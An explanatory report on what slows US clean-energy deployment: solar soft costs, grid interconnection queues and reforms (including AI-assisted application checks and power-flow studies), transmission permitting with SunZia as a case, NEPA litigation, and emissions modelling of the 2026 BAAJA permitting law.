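Permits, inspection and connection made up less than 4% of the price, so abolishing them would have saved little directly. The indirect saving could be larger. A long wait gives customers time to cancel, and the installer must then recover the cost of the lost sale from other customers. The process also takes up staff time with paperwork and repeat visits, the cost of which appears in the table as overhead or labour.

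Australia is the usual comparison because households there pay less than half the American price per watt for similar equipment. The difference is too large for permit fees alone to explain. Australian installers generally face simpler approvals, and they spend less on finding customers because rooftop solar is already common there. They also avoid the heavy American tariffs on imported panels. These causes reinforce one another, since lower prices make systems easier to sell, and installers with more sales can spread their overhead over more roofs.

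Klemun and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could make simpler, more standard equipment that takes less time to install, or that governments and installers could improve the process itself, for example by automating permitting. Advanced AI could plausibly help with both, and with design and sales. But people still have to install the panels on the roof, and not every soft cost is waste. Jessika Trancik, the study's senior author, points out that lower wages would also make solar power cheaper, and that this isn't necessarily something to aim for.

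### The same hardware in different countries

Trade policy can quickly change the price of identical hardware. In 2025 the average battery pack cost 44% more in North America than in China, according to BloombergNEF. By 2026 the gap was about 65%, as the average price rose to $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China. Kothari attributes the North American increase to the Trump administration's tariffs and to more local production. In Europe, which had better access to Chinese batteries and more competition, the price fell by 4% to $130.

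These price differences only partly explain why the same technology spreads at different speeds. China builds several times as much solar capacity a year as the United States. It has the cheapest equipment, and its large state-owned power companies also build to national plans.

Pakistan lacks cheap finance and factories like China's, but its households, farms and businesses have bought huge numbers of Chinese panels in the 2020s, mainly because electricity from the grid was expensive and unreliable. Buyers who use the power on site also don't have to wait for a new power line. American homeowners usually have a reliable supply already, so they have less reason to put up with the cost and paperwork.

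American rules have not prevented developers from building solar power on a large scale. Solar made up 13% of the country's large-scale generating capacity by September 2026, according to US Energy Information Administration figures reported in *Co-located solar, storage jumps to 16% of all installations* (DiGangi, 2026). Developers are also quick to adopt new combinations of hardware. The share of solar projects with batteries on the same site rose from 2% in 2017 to 16% in 2026, and planned projects would take it past 30% within two years.

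American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2026. Some of it may not be built, and many projects wait years for a grid connection. But developers would have little reason to plan so many projects if permits and local opposition stopped most of them. These obstacles seem to make American solar power slower and more expensive to build without stopping it.

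## Connecting new power plants to the American grid

A large solar farm needs a connection to the transmission network as well as cheap panels. Before the farm can connect, the grid operator must study how it would affect the network, what new equipment it would require and who should pay for it. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a yearly survey by a US government laboratory, covers the connection queues of more than 50 grid operators.

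The typical plant that started up in 2015 had applied for its grid connection 36 months earlier. By 2024 that gap had grown to 55 months, according to Berkeley Lab. In 2025 it was more than five years, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition of the lab's report. These figures cover only part of the country because some regions don't publish the dates.

### From application to operation

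Most regions now follow roughly the same steps.

1. Application. The developer submits technical data, pays deposits and proves site control, meaning a legal right to use the land.
2. Checks. The operator's staff confirm that the application is complete and correct. PJM, the largest US grid operator, allows 91 days for this. Its network serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia.
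3. Power-flow studies. Engineers start from a base case, a computer model of the grid as they expect it to be. They add the proposed plants and calculate how much power would run through each line, for example at the summer peak or when demand is low. If a line would overload, they add an upgrade to the model and run it again, until no problems remain.
4. Allocation of costs. The operator divides the cost of the upgrades among the plants that make them necessary. Developers then decide whether to stay or withdraw, and leaving late usually costs more than leaving early.
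5. Agreement. After a more detailed study of the upgrades, the developer signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that every new plant needs before it can connect.
6. Construction. The utility that owns the lines builds the upgrades, and the developer builds the plant.

The developer also has to get equipment, financing, land-use permits and a buyer for the power, and may fail to get one of these even if the grid study goes well.

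Grid operators used to study connection requests one at a time, in order of arrival. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the country's transmission, issued Order 2023. It requires operators to study requests in groups, or clusters, and to favour projects that are ready over those that applied first. It also raised deposits, tightened the rules on site control and set penalties for operators that finish studies late. Before the order, operators only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time. Most regional operators had already moved to clusters by then, according to *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026).

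### Why one withdrawal forces new studies

Suppose three 200 MW solar farms apply to use a line that has room for only 300 MW more, and upgrading the line would cost $60 million.

| Farms still in the queue | Combined capacity | Upgrade needed? | Cost per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 600 MW | Yes | $20 million |
| Two | 400 MW | Yes | $30 million |
| One | 200 MW | No | Nothing |

The first withdrawal raises the cost for each of the other two farms by half. If that drives out a second farm, the third can connect without any upgrade. The operator has to repeat the study after each withdrawal, and each new result may change another developer's mind. Developers also have a reason to wait and hope that others leave first, which is one argument for charging those who withdraw late.

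Real clusters are far larger. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, studied 778 requests in its 2022 cluster, which together had more capacity than the whole region's demand. Each cluster's study also builds on those of earlier clusters, so a withdrawal from an old cluster can change the results for a newer one. In mid-2024 SPP, the operator for much of the Great Plains, was redoing studies for clusters from 2018 to 2023.

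Campbell and colleagues attribute much of the problem to developers learning the cost of connecting only after they apply. A developer can therefore reasonably apply at several sites, compare the costs and keep the cheapest. But the developer then withdraws the other applications, which makes more studies necessary.

### What 2,000 gigawatts in the queue means

At the end of 2025 the queues contained 2,061 GW of proposed capacity. Solar accounted for 773 GW, storage for 749 GW and wind for 220 GW, together about 85% of the total. Gas accounted for 253 GW, 86% more than a year earlier.

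Such totals make the queue look like a large supply of clean power waiting for permission to connect. *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026), a press release from Advanced Energy United, a trade association for clean energy companies, says that over a million megawatts of renewable power and storage has been "stuck in antiquated interconnection processes".

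The total capacity in the queue overstates what the queue is holding back, because developers never build most of what they propose. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. By number of projects, the share running is about 19%, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*. Smaller projects therefore seem more likely to get built.

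If developers built 13% of the current queue, they would add about 270 GW. Building all of it would take 24 years at 86 GW a year, the record pace they planned for 2026. The country couldn't use that much soon either. SPP, for example, has studied 340 GW since 2022, about six times its peak demand. Solar and wind farms run well below full capacity on average, but that explains only part of the difference.

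However, the 13% is partly a result of the queue. Some developers withdrew because a long wait or a large bill for upgrades ruined a project they would otherwise have built, and the figures don't separate them from developers who were only testing a site. The queue therefore delays or stops more than 13% of what is in it, but surely far less than all of it.

Developers withdrew requests to connect more than 750 GW of capacity in 2025. Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with Berkeley Lab, counts 733 GW withdrawn, 481 GW newly requested and 50 GW that began operating. In *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* (2026), the company links the withdrawals partly to that year's tax law, which moved up the end of tax credits for renewable power. Large clusters of projects in MISO and SPP had also reached deadlines for developers to commit or leave.

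A shorter queue therefore doesn't necessarily contain better projects. Campbell and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear whether the projects that leave are the weakest or those whose developers are least willing to take risks.

### Stricter entry rules

Stricter rules have shortened some queues. California's shrank by half in three years, from 363 GW to 182 GW, according to S&P Global (2026).

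PJM made the most drastic change. It stopped reviewing new requests in 2022, with more than 2,700 projects waiting, and spent four years working through the backlog. When it reopened, it asked developers for larger financial commitments and proof of site control at the start. PJM (2026) announced that developers had submitted 811 requests for 220 GW by the April deadline.

PJM accepted 715 of the applications. According to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026), 617 projects with 169 GW remained when the first study phase began on 28 September. Almost a quarter of all the applications had therefore dropped out before the studies started, when withdrawals do the least harm.

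The new requests in PJM differ greatly from the national queue. Gas plants made up 106 GW of the 220 GW, and solar farms without batteries only 15 GW. Faster connections there would therefore help gas about as much as all low-emission technologies together. People worried about blackouts or electricity bills may welcome that, but it weakens the case for treating queue reform as climate policy.

### What AI has sped up so far

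Grid operators are trying AI and other automation at several steps. PJM checks applications for missing or incorrect information with HyperQ, a tool built by Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. This checking is tedious because some documents must be on company letterhead or carry a handwritten signature, and others are technical drawings.

A Latitude Media article that Google paid for claims that HyperQ cuts weeks of work to minutes, even for applications of up to 6,000 pages. PJM has been more careful. In April 2026 it expected HyperQ to reduce study times, but in August it still planned to evaluate the effect throughout the first cycle, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

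PJM had planned 91 days for this step and announced the accepted projects 98 days after applications closed, so HyperQ doesn't seem to have shortened it much. It may still have helped staff handle 811 applications in that time. Even if the checks took no time, a five-year project would finish only about 5% sooner.

Automating power-flow studies could save more time. MISO took two years to study one large cluster by hand. In letters reported by Utility Dive, FERC commissioner David Rosner said that Pearl Street's software reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results. Engineers had already finished the study when the software was tested on it, so they had presumably fixed many of the problems in the data.

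MISO has since automated the first of its three study phases. That phase took about 90 days for the 2023 cluster, compared with more than two years in earlier cycles. The gain on this real study was large, but much smaller than in the test.

It has not yet made the whole process reliable. MISO's full cycle should take about a year but has recently taken three to four. Between January and June 2026, MISO postponed its schedule every month. Campbell and colleagues give several reasons why faster software may not be enough:

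- The automated estimates of upgrade costs are rough, and the owners of the lines still have to review them.
- Developers must decide whether to continue, and make payments, on the basis of those estimates. If the estimates are wrong, correcting them later could use up the time saved.
- Automation doesn't stop developers from withdrawing, and it doesn't create more room on the lines.

SPP provides better evidence for automation. It cut the time needed to build its base cases from 12 weeks to two and halved the staff time spent taking in each application. In September 2025 it announced that it had cleared its backlog. But it had also paused new applications and skipped a cluster, so software wasn't the only reason the backlog cleared.

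SPP now plans to replace its queue process with one that plans new grid capacity first and then charges developers a fixed fee per megawatt to connect at chosen locations, plus the cost of any local upgrades. Developers would know most of the cost before applying and would have less reason to submit speculative requests. SPP expects to get from application to agreement in 180 days, compared with at least a year under the old process. The plan could fail if the fee is too high. If it works, most of the gain will come from changing the rules, which didn't require advanced AI.

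Duke Energy, a large electric utility, has also successfully used AI to streamline parts of the connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

These improvements had not clearly sped up connections by mid-2026. Campbell and colleagues wrote in June that "there is not yet strong evidence that interconnection speed has improved". Advanced Energy United, whose members want further reform, commissioned their work, but Berkeley Lab also considered it too early to judge the effects.

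The usual measure, the time from application to start-up, responds slowly to changes in the process. A plant that started up in 2025 had typically applied around 2020, before Order 2023 and most of the new software. Its long wait is weak evidence of how quickly a grid operator would handle a request today.

More recent data are encouraging. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 in 2025. Projects that withdrew had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35. The drop in time before withdrawal is probably the better early sign, because developers who learn sooner that a site won't work can leave before others depend on them. That time fell even though PJM was removing hundreds of requests from 2022 and 2023, which should have raised it. Still, six months is a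 short period, and neither figure shows how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Approved but not built

An interconnection agreement often doesn't lead to a power plant. PJM had 51 GW of capacity that had signed agreements but wasn't yet running in August 2026, and 49 GW at the end of September. Nearly all of it seems to be low-emission, since Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* reports that more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries can now connect.

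PJM blames hurdles such as state permits and equipment shortages. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) emphasises developers' need for contracts with data centres and for more transmission. Thomas heads a group that represents power producers, and both PJM and the developers stress causes that they don't control.

Campbell and colleagues collected the operators' own breakdowns of what causes delays after an agreement.

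| Cause of delay | PJM, 2023–2025 | MISO, 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and regulation | 29% | 18% |
| Supply chain | 23% | 8% |
| Owners of the transmission lines | 11% | 40% |
| Contracts to sell the power | not separate | 11% |
| Testing | 9% | not separate |
| Economic reasons | not separate | 8% |
| Other | 28% | 15% |

The operators define the categories differently, so small differences mean little, but the main obstacle varies by region. Faster permits would help PJM more than MISO, where the largest single cause of delay is utilities not finishing their part of the work. AI might help with permit applications or schedules, but developers would still have to wait for transformers and construction crews.

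New York has a similar problem. More than 100 clean energy projects, totaling over 14,000 MW, have completed the state's connection process since 2019. Only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 MW, were under construction in June 2026, according to NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026). NYISO runs the state's grid and has an interest in showing that its own studies aren't causing the delays, but the gap between the number of projects that have completed the process and the number under construction is too large to dismiss.

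At the end of 2025, 536 GW of the capacity in the queue nationwide had a draft or signed connection agreement. Historically, developers have withdrawn more than 40% of capacity even after signing. If they withdrew 40% of this capacity, about 320 GW would remain, or nearly four years of building at the pace planned for 2026. This suggests that faster studies alone wouldn't greatly increase construction in the next few years, although some stock of approved projects is normal because plants take time to build, and some of these projects may be in the wrong places.

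The studies still matter for projects that haven't reached an agreement, and they can reveal a shortage of grid capacity. In 2025 PJM picked 51 projects for a fast track because they seemed likely to finish soon. One then faced upgrade costs of up to $1.3 billion, and developers have withdrawn 28% of the capacity. In June 2026 the upgrade costs for the wider group of projects fell from $15.5 billion to $5.2 billion, largely because PJM now counted upgrades it had already planned for the region. Better planning of new lines helped those developers more than a faster study that found the same costs could have.

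### PJM's plan to halve the study time

On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan called Fast Energization, which would cut the study process from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes three main changes. PJM would study new power plants together with large electricity users such as data centres, give developers early results, and require money and proof of readiness sooner.

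If a plant takes five years from application to operation, cutting a year from the study reduces the total to four. That 1.25-fold speed-up is useful but much smaller than the headline figure. The process would start in late 2027, and the first projects wouldn't complete it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

Some large electricity users oppose the plan, though they would benefit from faster connections. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned in October that combined studies could complicate the process and lengthen delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Isabel Miller, 2026). In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) argues on behalf of corporate energy buyers that the plan would slow both new plants and new customers.

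Studying power plants and data centres together could plausibly lead to more repeat studies. They use the same lines, so a data centre that withdraws changes the flows for power plants too, and one cancellation could force new studies for both groups. But separate studies can miss how plants and data centres affect each other, and stricter entry rules may limit cancellations. Nobody can know which effect will be larger until PJM tries combined studies.

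PJM also has a temporary fast track that takes about ten months. It accepts up to ten requests a year, each for at least 250 MW and able to start operating within three years (Howland, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*, 2026). In October 2026, PJM accepted the first three projects, two batteries and a gas plant upgrade, which are due to start in mid-2029 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects*, 2026). Even though these projects were chosen because they can move quickly, most of the time left before they start will come after the study.

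Fast tracks can also delay other projects. Campbell and colleagues warn that the selected projects may use up limited transmission capacity, and that similar schemes in MISO and SPP have mostly favoured gas plants and utilities over independent developers.

### Connecting first in Texas

Texas has avoided much of this delay by requiring less before a plant connects. In most other regions, developers usually seek a connection that lets the grid take their power even when demand is highest. The grid operator must therefore check whether the power could reach customers under difficult conditions, and it often requires expensive upgrades before the plant can connect.

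ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, uses an approach called connect and manage. ERCOT checks that a new plant can connect safely, but doesn't require the grid to have enough capacity to deliver all the plant's power at all times. If a line is full, ERCOT tells plants to reduce their output.

According to the Senate committee, Texas added about 43 GW of new capacity this way between 2020 and 2024, while PJM added 18 GW on a grid twice as large. Relative to grid size, Texas therefore added almost five times as much. The committee also says that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country.

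The committee gives these figures in support of a bill that would make other operators offer a similar service. FERC has provided for such a service since 2003, but many operators run it in a way that saves developers little time or money.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the connection rules. Campbell and colleagues attribute part of Texas's advantage to easier siting and permits. Another difference is that PJM pays plants in advance to be available when demand is high, so it needs to know that their electricity can reach customers. Texas makes no such payments, which makes it easier to connect a plant without that guarantee.

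Connect and manage has drawbacks too. Developers lose income when ERCOT tells them to cut output, and crowded lines are the main risk that leads them to withdraw. Customers pay for most grid upgrades, although since January 2026 developers have had to pay any connection equipment costs above an allowance of $14 million or $20 million, depending on the voltage. Connecting plants first has not removed the need to expand the grid, and Texas has approved more than $30 billion of new high-voltage lines.

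California uses a more limited version of the same idea. Its grid operator has automatic systems that detect particular problems on the grid and respond, for example by cutting a plant's output. The operator estimates that these systems have made room for about 21 GW of additional capacity, though they are becoming hard to manage as their number grows. New England's operator sharply limits their use. The technology exists in both places, but the operators differ, mainly in how much risk and complexity they will accept.

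## Long-distance power lines and the 2026 US permitting law

Faster connection studies help less when the lines are full. *We can't decarbonize if we can't build* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the United States built only 411 miles of new high-capacity transmission line in 2025. Analysts estimate that deep cuts in emissions would take roughly 5,000 miles a year. The estimate varies with the scenario, and utilities can also carry more power on existing routes by replacing old wires, but even 2,500 miles a year would be about six times the 2025 total.

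Long-distance power lines are a useful test of whether deployment is the bottleneck, because they need very little invention. High-voltage direct current, which carries power over long distances with small losses, has been in commercial use since 1954. Yet a high-voltage line between American states takes ten years on average, if anyone builds it at all, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026).

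### SunZia's seventeen years before construction

SunZia is a 550-mile line designed to carry wind power from central New Mexico to southern Arizona. Heatmap's *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA's Transmission Section* (2026) reports that Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico opened his presentation of the 2026 permitting bill with SunZia. Developers proposed the line in 2006, and construction began in September 2023.

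| Period | What happened | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to mid-2009 | Developers planned the line and applied to cross federal land | 3 |
| Mid-2009 to mid-2013 | First federal environmental review | 4 |
| Mid-2013 to January 2015 | Dispute with the military over the route, then federal approval | 1½ |
| 2015 to 2018 | Arizona approved the line, New Mexico refused | 3½ |
| 2018 to 2020 | Developers reworked the route | 1½ |
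| 2020 to May 2023 | Second federal review, for the new route | 3 |
| May to September 2023 | Final preparations | ½ |

Federal environmental review accounted for about seven of the seventeen years, more than any other cause. Even if both reviews had taken no time, the developers would still have waited about ten years, making the process 1.7 times as fast.

The other problems also helped cause the second review. The first route passed near White Sands Missile Range, where the military tests low-flying missiles, and the developers had to agree to bury parts of the line. New Mexico's regulators rejected the application in 2018, saying it lacked detail about the route. When the developers chose a different route, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, had to review it.

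The financing stage is harder to date because the search for customers overlapped with the other stages. Lenders won't fund a line until it has customers, and the wind developers who would use it won't build without a line. Pattern Energy, which was developing the wind farms, bought the line in 2022, bringing both under one owner. It closed $11 billion of financing in December 2023, a few months after construction began.

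The best-known lawsuit was filed in January 2024, too late to account for any of the seventeen years. Two tribes, the Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache, joined two conservation groups in suing over the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A judge refused to stop the work, though an appeals court revived the case in 2025. Fear of lawsuits may account for some of the seventeen years, since agencies write long reviews partly so that they can defend them in court.

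### How China builds faster

China's Changji–Guquan line is about 2,000 miles long and can carry 12 GW, four times as much as SunZia. It is one of the country's ultra-high-voltage lines, which for direct current means 800 kilovolts or more. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of the Chinese network, started building it in early 2016 and was sending power through it by late 2019.

Those dates leave out the planning, which can take years because provinces bargain over who will supply the power and who must buy it. Even if planning added four years, State Grid would have finished its line in about half the time SunZia's developers needed to start building theirs.

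In China, the central government approves the line and rural land belongs to village collectives, so State Grid doesn't have to persuade landowners and state regulators one by one. Villagers get compensation for the ground under the towers, but they have little power to refuse the line or change its route. Courts rarely stop a national project, so the San Pedro Valley lawsuit would have had very little chance there.

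Giving up local consent also removes a check on bad plans. A line from Gansu to Hunan that opened in 2017 ran far below capacity for years, partly because Hunan's grid was too weak.

Germany's experience suggests that a country can speed up approvals without going so far. According to King and colleagues, the German regulator approved 45% more kilometres of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024, after the government simplified the process. But approved lines still have to be built, and one year's rise could partly reflect when the applications arrived.

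### How long reviews take and how often people sue

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to complete an environmental review, a study of a project's likely environmental effects, before approving the project. The law prescribes a procedure and doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option. Most decisions get a short review. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2014 that about 95% fell into categories that agencies had already judged harmless, and under 1% needed a full environmental impact statement.

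Large power lines are often in that 1%. The median full review took 34 months for a transmission line and 15 for a pipeline, according to King and colleagues' analysis of 88 reviews. Longer lines tended to have longer reviews. An interstate line takes ten years on average, so abolishing a 34-month review would still leave about seven years.

One likely reason for the gap is that one federal commission approves the route of an interstate gas pipeline, while a power line needs permission from each state it crosses. A state that gets few of the benefits has little reason to approve the line.

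*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023), by Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University, covers 355 projects that completed a full review between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them before the projects were built.

| Type of project | Share that faced a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Solar | nearly two-thirds |
| Pipelines | 50% |
| Wind | 38% |
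| Transmission lines | 31% |
| All 355 projects | 28% |

The figures for individual technologies are based on few projects. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, found almost the reverse order in 2025, with lawsuits against nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Both studies cover only projects that had a full review, so neither shows that a typical solar farm ends up in court.

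The same institute found that challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. Some of the 15-month difference is probably due to the projects themselves, because people are more likely to sue over large or badly placed ones.

Joule Post also quotes the Breakthrough Institute's finding that litigation delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, even though agencies won 71% of the cases. The 3.9-year average covers only cases that reached an appeals court, which are the slowest, and it measures the time from the end of the review to the end of the case. Developers can often keep building during that time, as SunZia's developer did.

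Much of the delay arises outside federal review. In a 2024 Berkeley Lab survey, wind and solar developers said they had cancelled about a third of their siting applications over the previous five years, and that about half of their projects had faced delays of at least six months. The three leading causes were local rules, grid connections and community opposition.

### Governments that say no

Local governments have increasingly banned wind and solar farms or restricted them so tightly that nobody can build them. By mid-2025, Columbia University's Sabin Center had counted 459 counties and towns in 44 states with severe restrictions, up from 395 a year earlier. A 2021 Ohio law lets counties put land off limits to large wind and solar farms, a power they don't have over gas wells.

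Residents have real reasons to object, since a solar farm can change the view for decades while most of the power goes elsewhere. A ban also stops neighbours who would like to lease their land. Once a county has banned solar farms, a quicker or better study won't necessarily lead it to reverse the decision.

The federal government halted construction of offshore wind farms it had already approved. In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind off New York, then let it resume a month later. In August it stopped Revolution Wind off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete, until a judge lifted the order. In December it halted all five large wind farms then under construction off the East Coast, citing national security. Judges let all five resume within about six weeks.

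These projects had finished their reviews, raised their money and hired their ships. The delay was a political choice, and Equinor put its losses at up to $50 million a week. The orders may also have a lasting effect on projects that were never stopped, because lenders now have to consider that the government might halt a project even after it has a federal permit.

### What the new law changes

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the process in decades. Its main changes for energy projects, as Joule Post and Hausfather describe them, are these:

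| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Review that a court finds flawed | The court could cancel the approval or halt construction | The project may continue while the agency corrects the review |
| Who can sue | Anyone who claimed injury | People who raised the issue during public comment and claim direct harm |
| State that doesn't act on a power line | Could hold it up for years | Federal regulators can approve the line after a year |
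| Permit already issued | Easier for an agency to revoke | The agency needs strong evidence |
| Expansion of an existing gas pipeline | Environmental review | Exempt |
| State refusal of a water permit | Broad grounds | Clear and convincing evidence |

A 2023 law gave agencies two years to finish a full review, and BAAJA adds ways to enforce deadlines. In the bill as introduced, a developer could take a late agency to court, and senior staff would have to spend at least half their working week on the overdue decision. The agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the decision was made. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer and fierce critic of the bill, questions whether the constitution allows such penalties.

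The 150-day limit for filing suit may change little. Bookbinder considers it more than enough time for anyone who followed the review, and says opponents always try to sue quickly anyway. The rule on flawed reviews matters much more, because a lawsuit under NEPA can no longer stop a project by itself. Opponents can still sue under other laws, but they must meet a higher standard to halt the work during the case.

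The law would have only partly helped SunZia. Firm deadlines might have cut a year or two from each federal review. But a backstop for states that fail to act might not have applied, because New Mexico's regulators had answered the application. It also would not have addressed the dispute over the missile range, which was between two parts of the federal government.

Offshore wind would have gained more from the protection of issued permits. Senators narrowed the national security exception before the final vote, according to Hausfather. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, still warned that the revised text might not prevent new action against clean energy projects in the near term.

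### What the models assume

Several groups estimated the bill's effect on emissions before it passed. They used models that find the cheapest set of power plants and lines to meet demand, within limits that the modeller sets. To represent the bill, the modeller loosens some of these limits and compares the result with a run that keeps them.

*BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026), by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, assumes what the law would change and calculates the value of those changes. Without the law, the model can't add lines between grid regions until 2038, and those lines cost 30% more. With the law, it can add them from 2032 without the extra cost, existing lines carry 10% more power by then, and limits on new wind and solar farms end by 2028. Because these changes are assumptions, the model can't show whether the law will produce them.

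King and colleagues use Rhodium's model of the whole economy, and include easier construction of power lines and gas pipelines and a rule that data centres must pay for the grid costs they cause. They modelled the bill under conditions ranging from expensive gas and cheap renewable power to cheap gas, expensive renewable power and rapid economic growth. It lowers US emissions in every case, by 5 to 148 million tonnes in 2040, or at most about 4%. It also adds 17 to 249 GW of clean power and raises exports of liquefied natural gas by 8–15%.

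Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* covers only the power sector, in 90 regions, and leaves out the law's pipeline provisions. In its central case, the US has 30% more transmission capacity by 2041 than it would without the law, and more than twice as much between regions. Emissions from power plants fall by about 6% by 2041, according to Hausfather. The cumulative saving is about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

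The next table adds a study by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES) and Greenline, and NRDC's two cases.

| Model | Part of the economy | Year | Change in emissions, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | All | 2040 | −5 to −148 |
| Resources for the Future | Power | 2040 | −50 to −175 |
| C2ES and Greenline | Power | 2035 | −173 |
| NRDC, low emissions | Power | 2038 | −54 |
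| NRDC, high emissions | Power | 2038 | +30 |

NRDC argues that the other groups credit the law with too much. Order 1920, which federal regulators issued in 2024, already requires grid operators to plan regional lines for the long term. NRDC says the other groups count all the benefits of such planning as new and leave out equipment tariffs and the Trump administration's continued obstruction of wind power. The first point is a good one, because in NRDC's low-emissions case the order cuts emissions by another 39 million tonnes in 2038, on top of the law's 54 million.

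The high-emissions case is much weaker evidence. It combines the law with cheaper gas, more demand from data centres and blocked permits for renewable power. NRDC didn't model those conditions without the law, so they could account for most of the increase. NRDC describes the case as a bound on the likely outcome and says the case's assumptions may not be fully due to the law.

*Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Kircher, 2026) uses a different method and reaches a more pessimistic result. Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, compares the actual 2025 with a hypothetical 2025 in which the law was already in full effect, and assigns probabilities to the uncertain inputs. Kircher estimates a probability of at least 75% that the law would raise domestic energy emissions, because it would help fossil fuel companies more than clean energy companies.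 The disagreement is largely about how much more gas Americans would burn if pipelines were easier to build.

Rhodium's Ben King said in Heatmap's *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026) that the modeling results are a better guide to whether emissions would rise or fall than to the exact amount. That seems right, though even the direction isn't certain, since Kircher dissents.

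### How much of a bottleneck is permitting?

Rhodium's best case for the law is a 4% cut in emissions, a small effect for a law that loosens federal permitting this much, which suggests that permitting is not the main thing holding back American emission cuts. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects US emissions in 2040 at 27–41% below their 2005 level under the policies in place in June 2026, depending on fuel prices, technology costs and economic growth. That range spans roughly 900 million tonnes a year, about six times the law's largest estimated effect.

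An earlier estimate was much higher. Jenkins, Farbes and colleagues (2022), in *Electricity Transmission is Key to Unlock the Full Potential*, studied the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. They found that if the grid kept growing by only 1% a year, the US would lose over 80% of the law's emission cuts in 2030, or about 800 million tonnes. At 1.5% growth, the loss fell to roughly 25%.

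The two estimates use different models and years, but the change in policy probably explains much of the difference. In 2022, generous tax credits were about to pay for many wind and solar farms, and the grid was the obstacle to building them. Congress cut those credits in 2025, so fewer farms are on the way and a better grid has less to connect. Permitting limits clean energy more when other policies support it, and BAAJA would achieve more if a future Congress restored the credits.

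The models also don't cover every provision of the law, and the law leaves counties free to ban solar farms. The evidence that approval and planning are the bottleneck is strong for long-distance power lines, since Resources for the Future expects transmission capacity between regions to more than double under the law. For overall emissions, approval and planning are one constraint among several, and easing them also allows more gas development.

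### Objections and replies

Hardly anyone objected to the power lines. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill over its other provisions called its grid reforms vital.

Huntington's *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (2026) reports that tribes opposed the changes to historic preservation law, which remove the duty to consult them about certain projects. Senator Alex Padilla of California feared the destruction of sacred places "without adequate legal recourse". Senator Adam Schiff's amendment to strike the changes failed, with 36 other senators supporting it. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supporters' guide from the Institute for Progress, says that the bill writes consultation into law while giving agencies more power to decide and courts less power to intervene.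 That arrangement offers little to a tribe that complains that an agency consulted it badly, as in the SunZia case.

Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues on behalf of the legal group Earthjustice that nobody can enforce environmental review without a real remedy in court. Bookbinder expects agencies to put in as little effort as possible, because a bad review no longer puts the project at risk. But Bookbinder concedes that the change is smaller than it looks, because courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a flawed review, especially after the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer to agencies.

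Supporters can reply that agencies usually won these cases anyway, so the old rules mostly caused delay. That is reasonable for the average case, but it doesn't help people who live near a mine that an agency approved after a bad review, since the mine can keep operating while the agency corrects the review.

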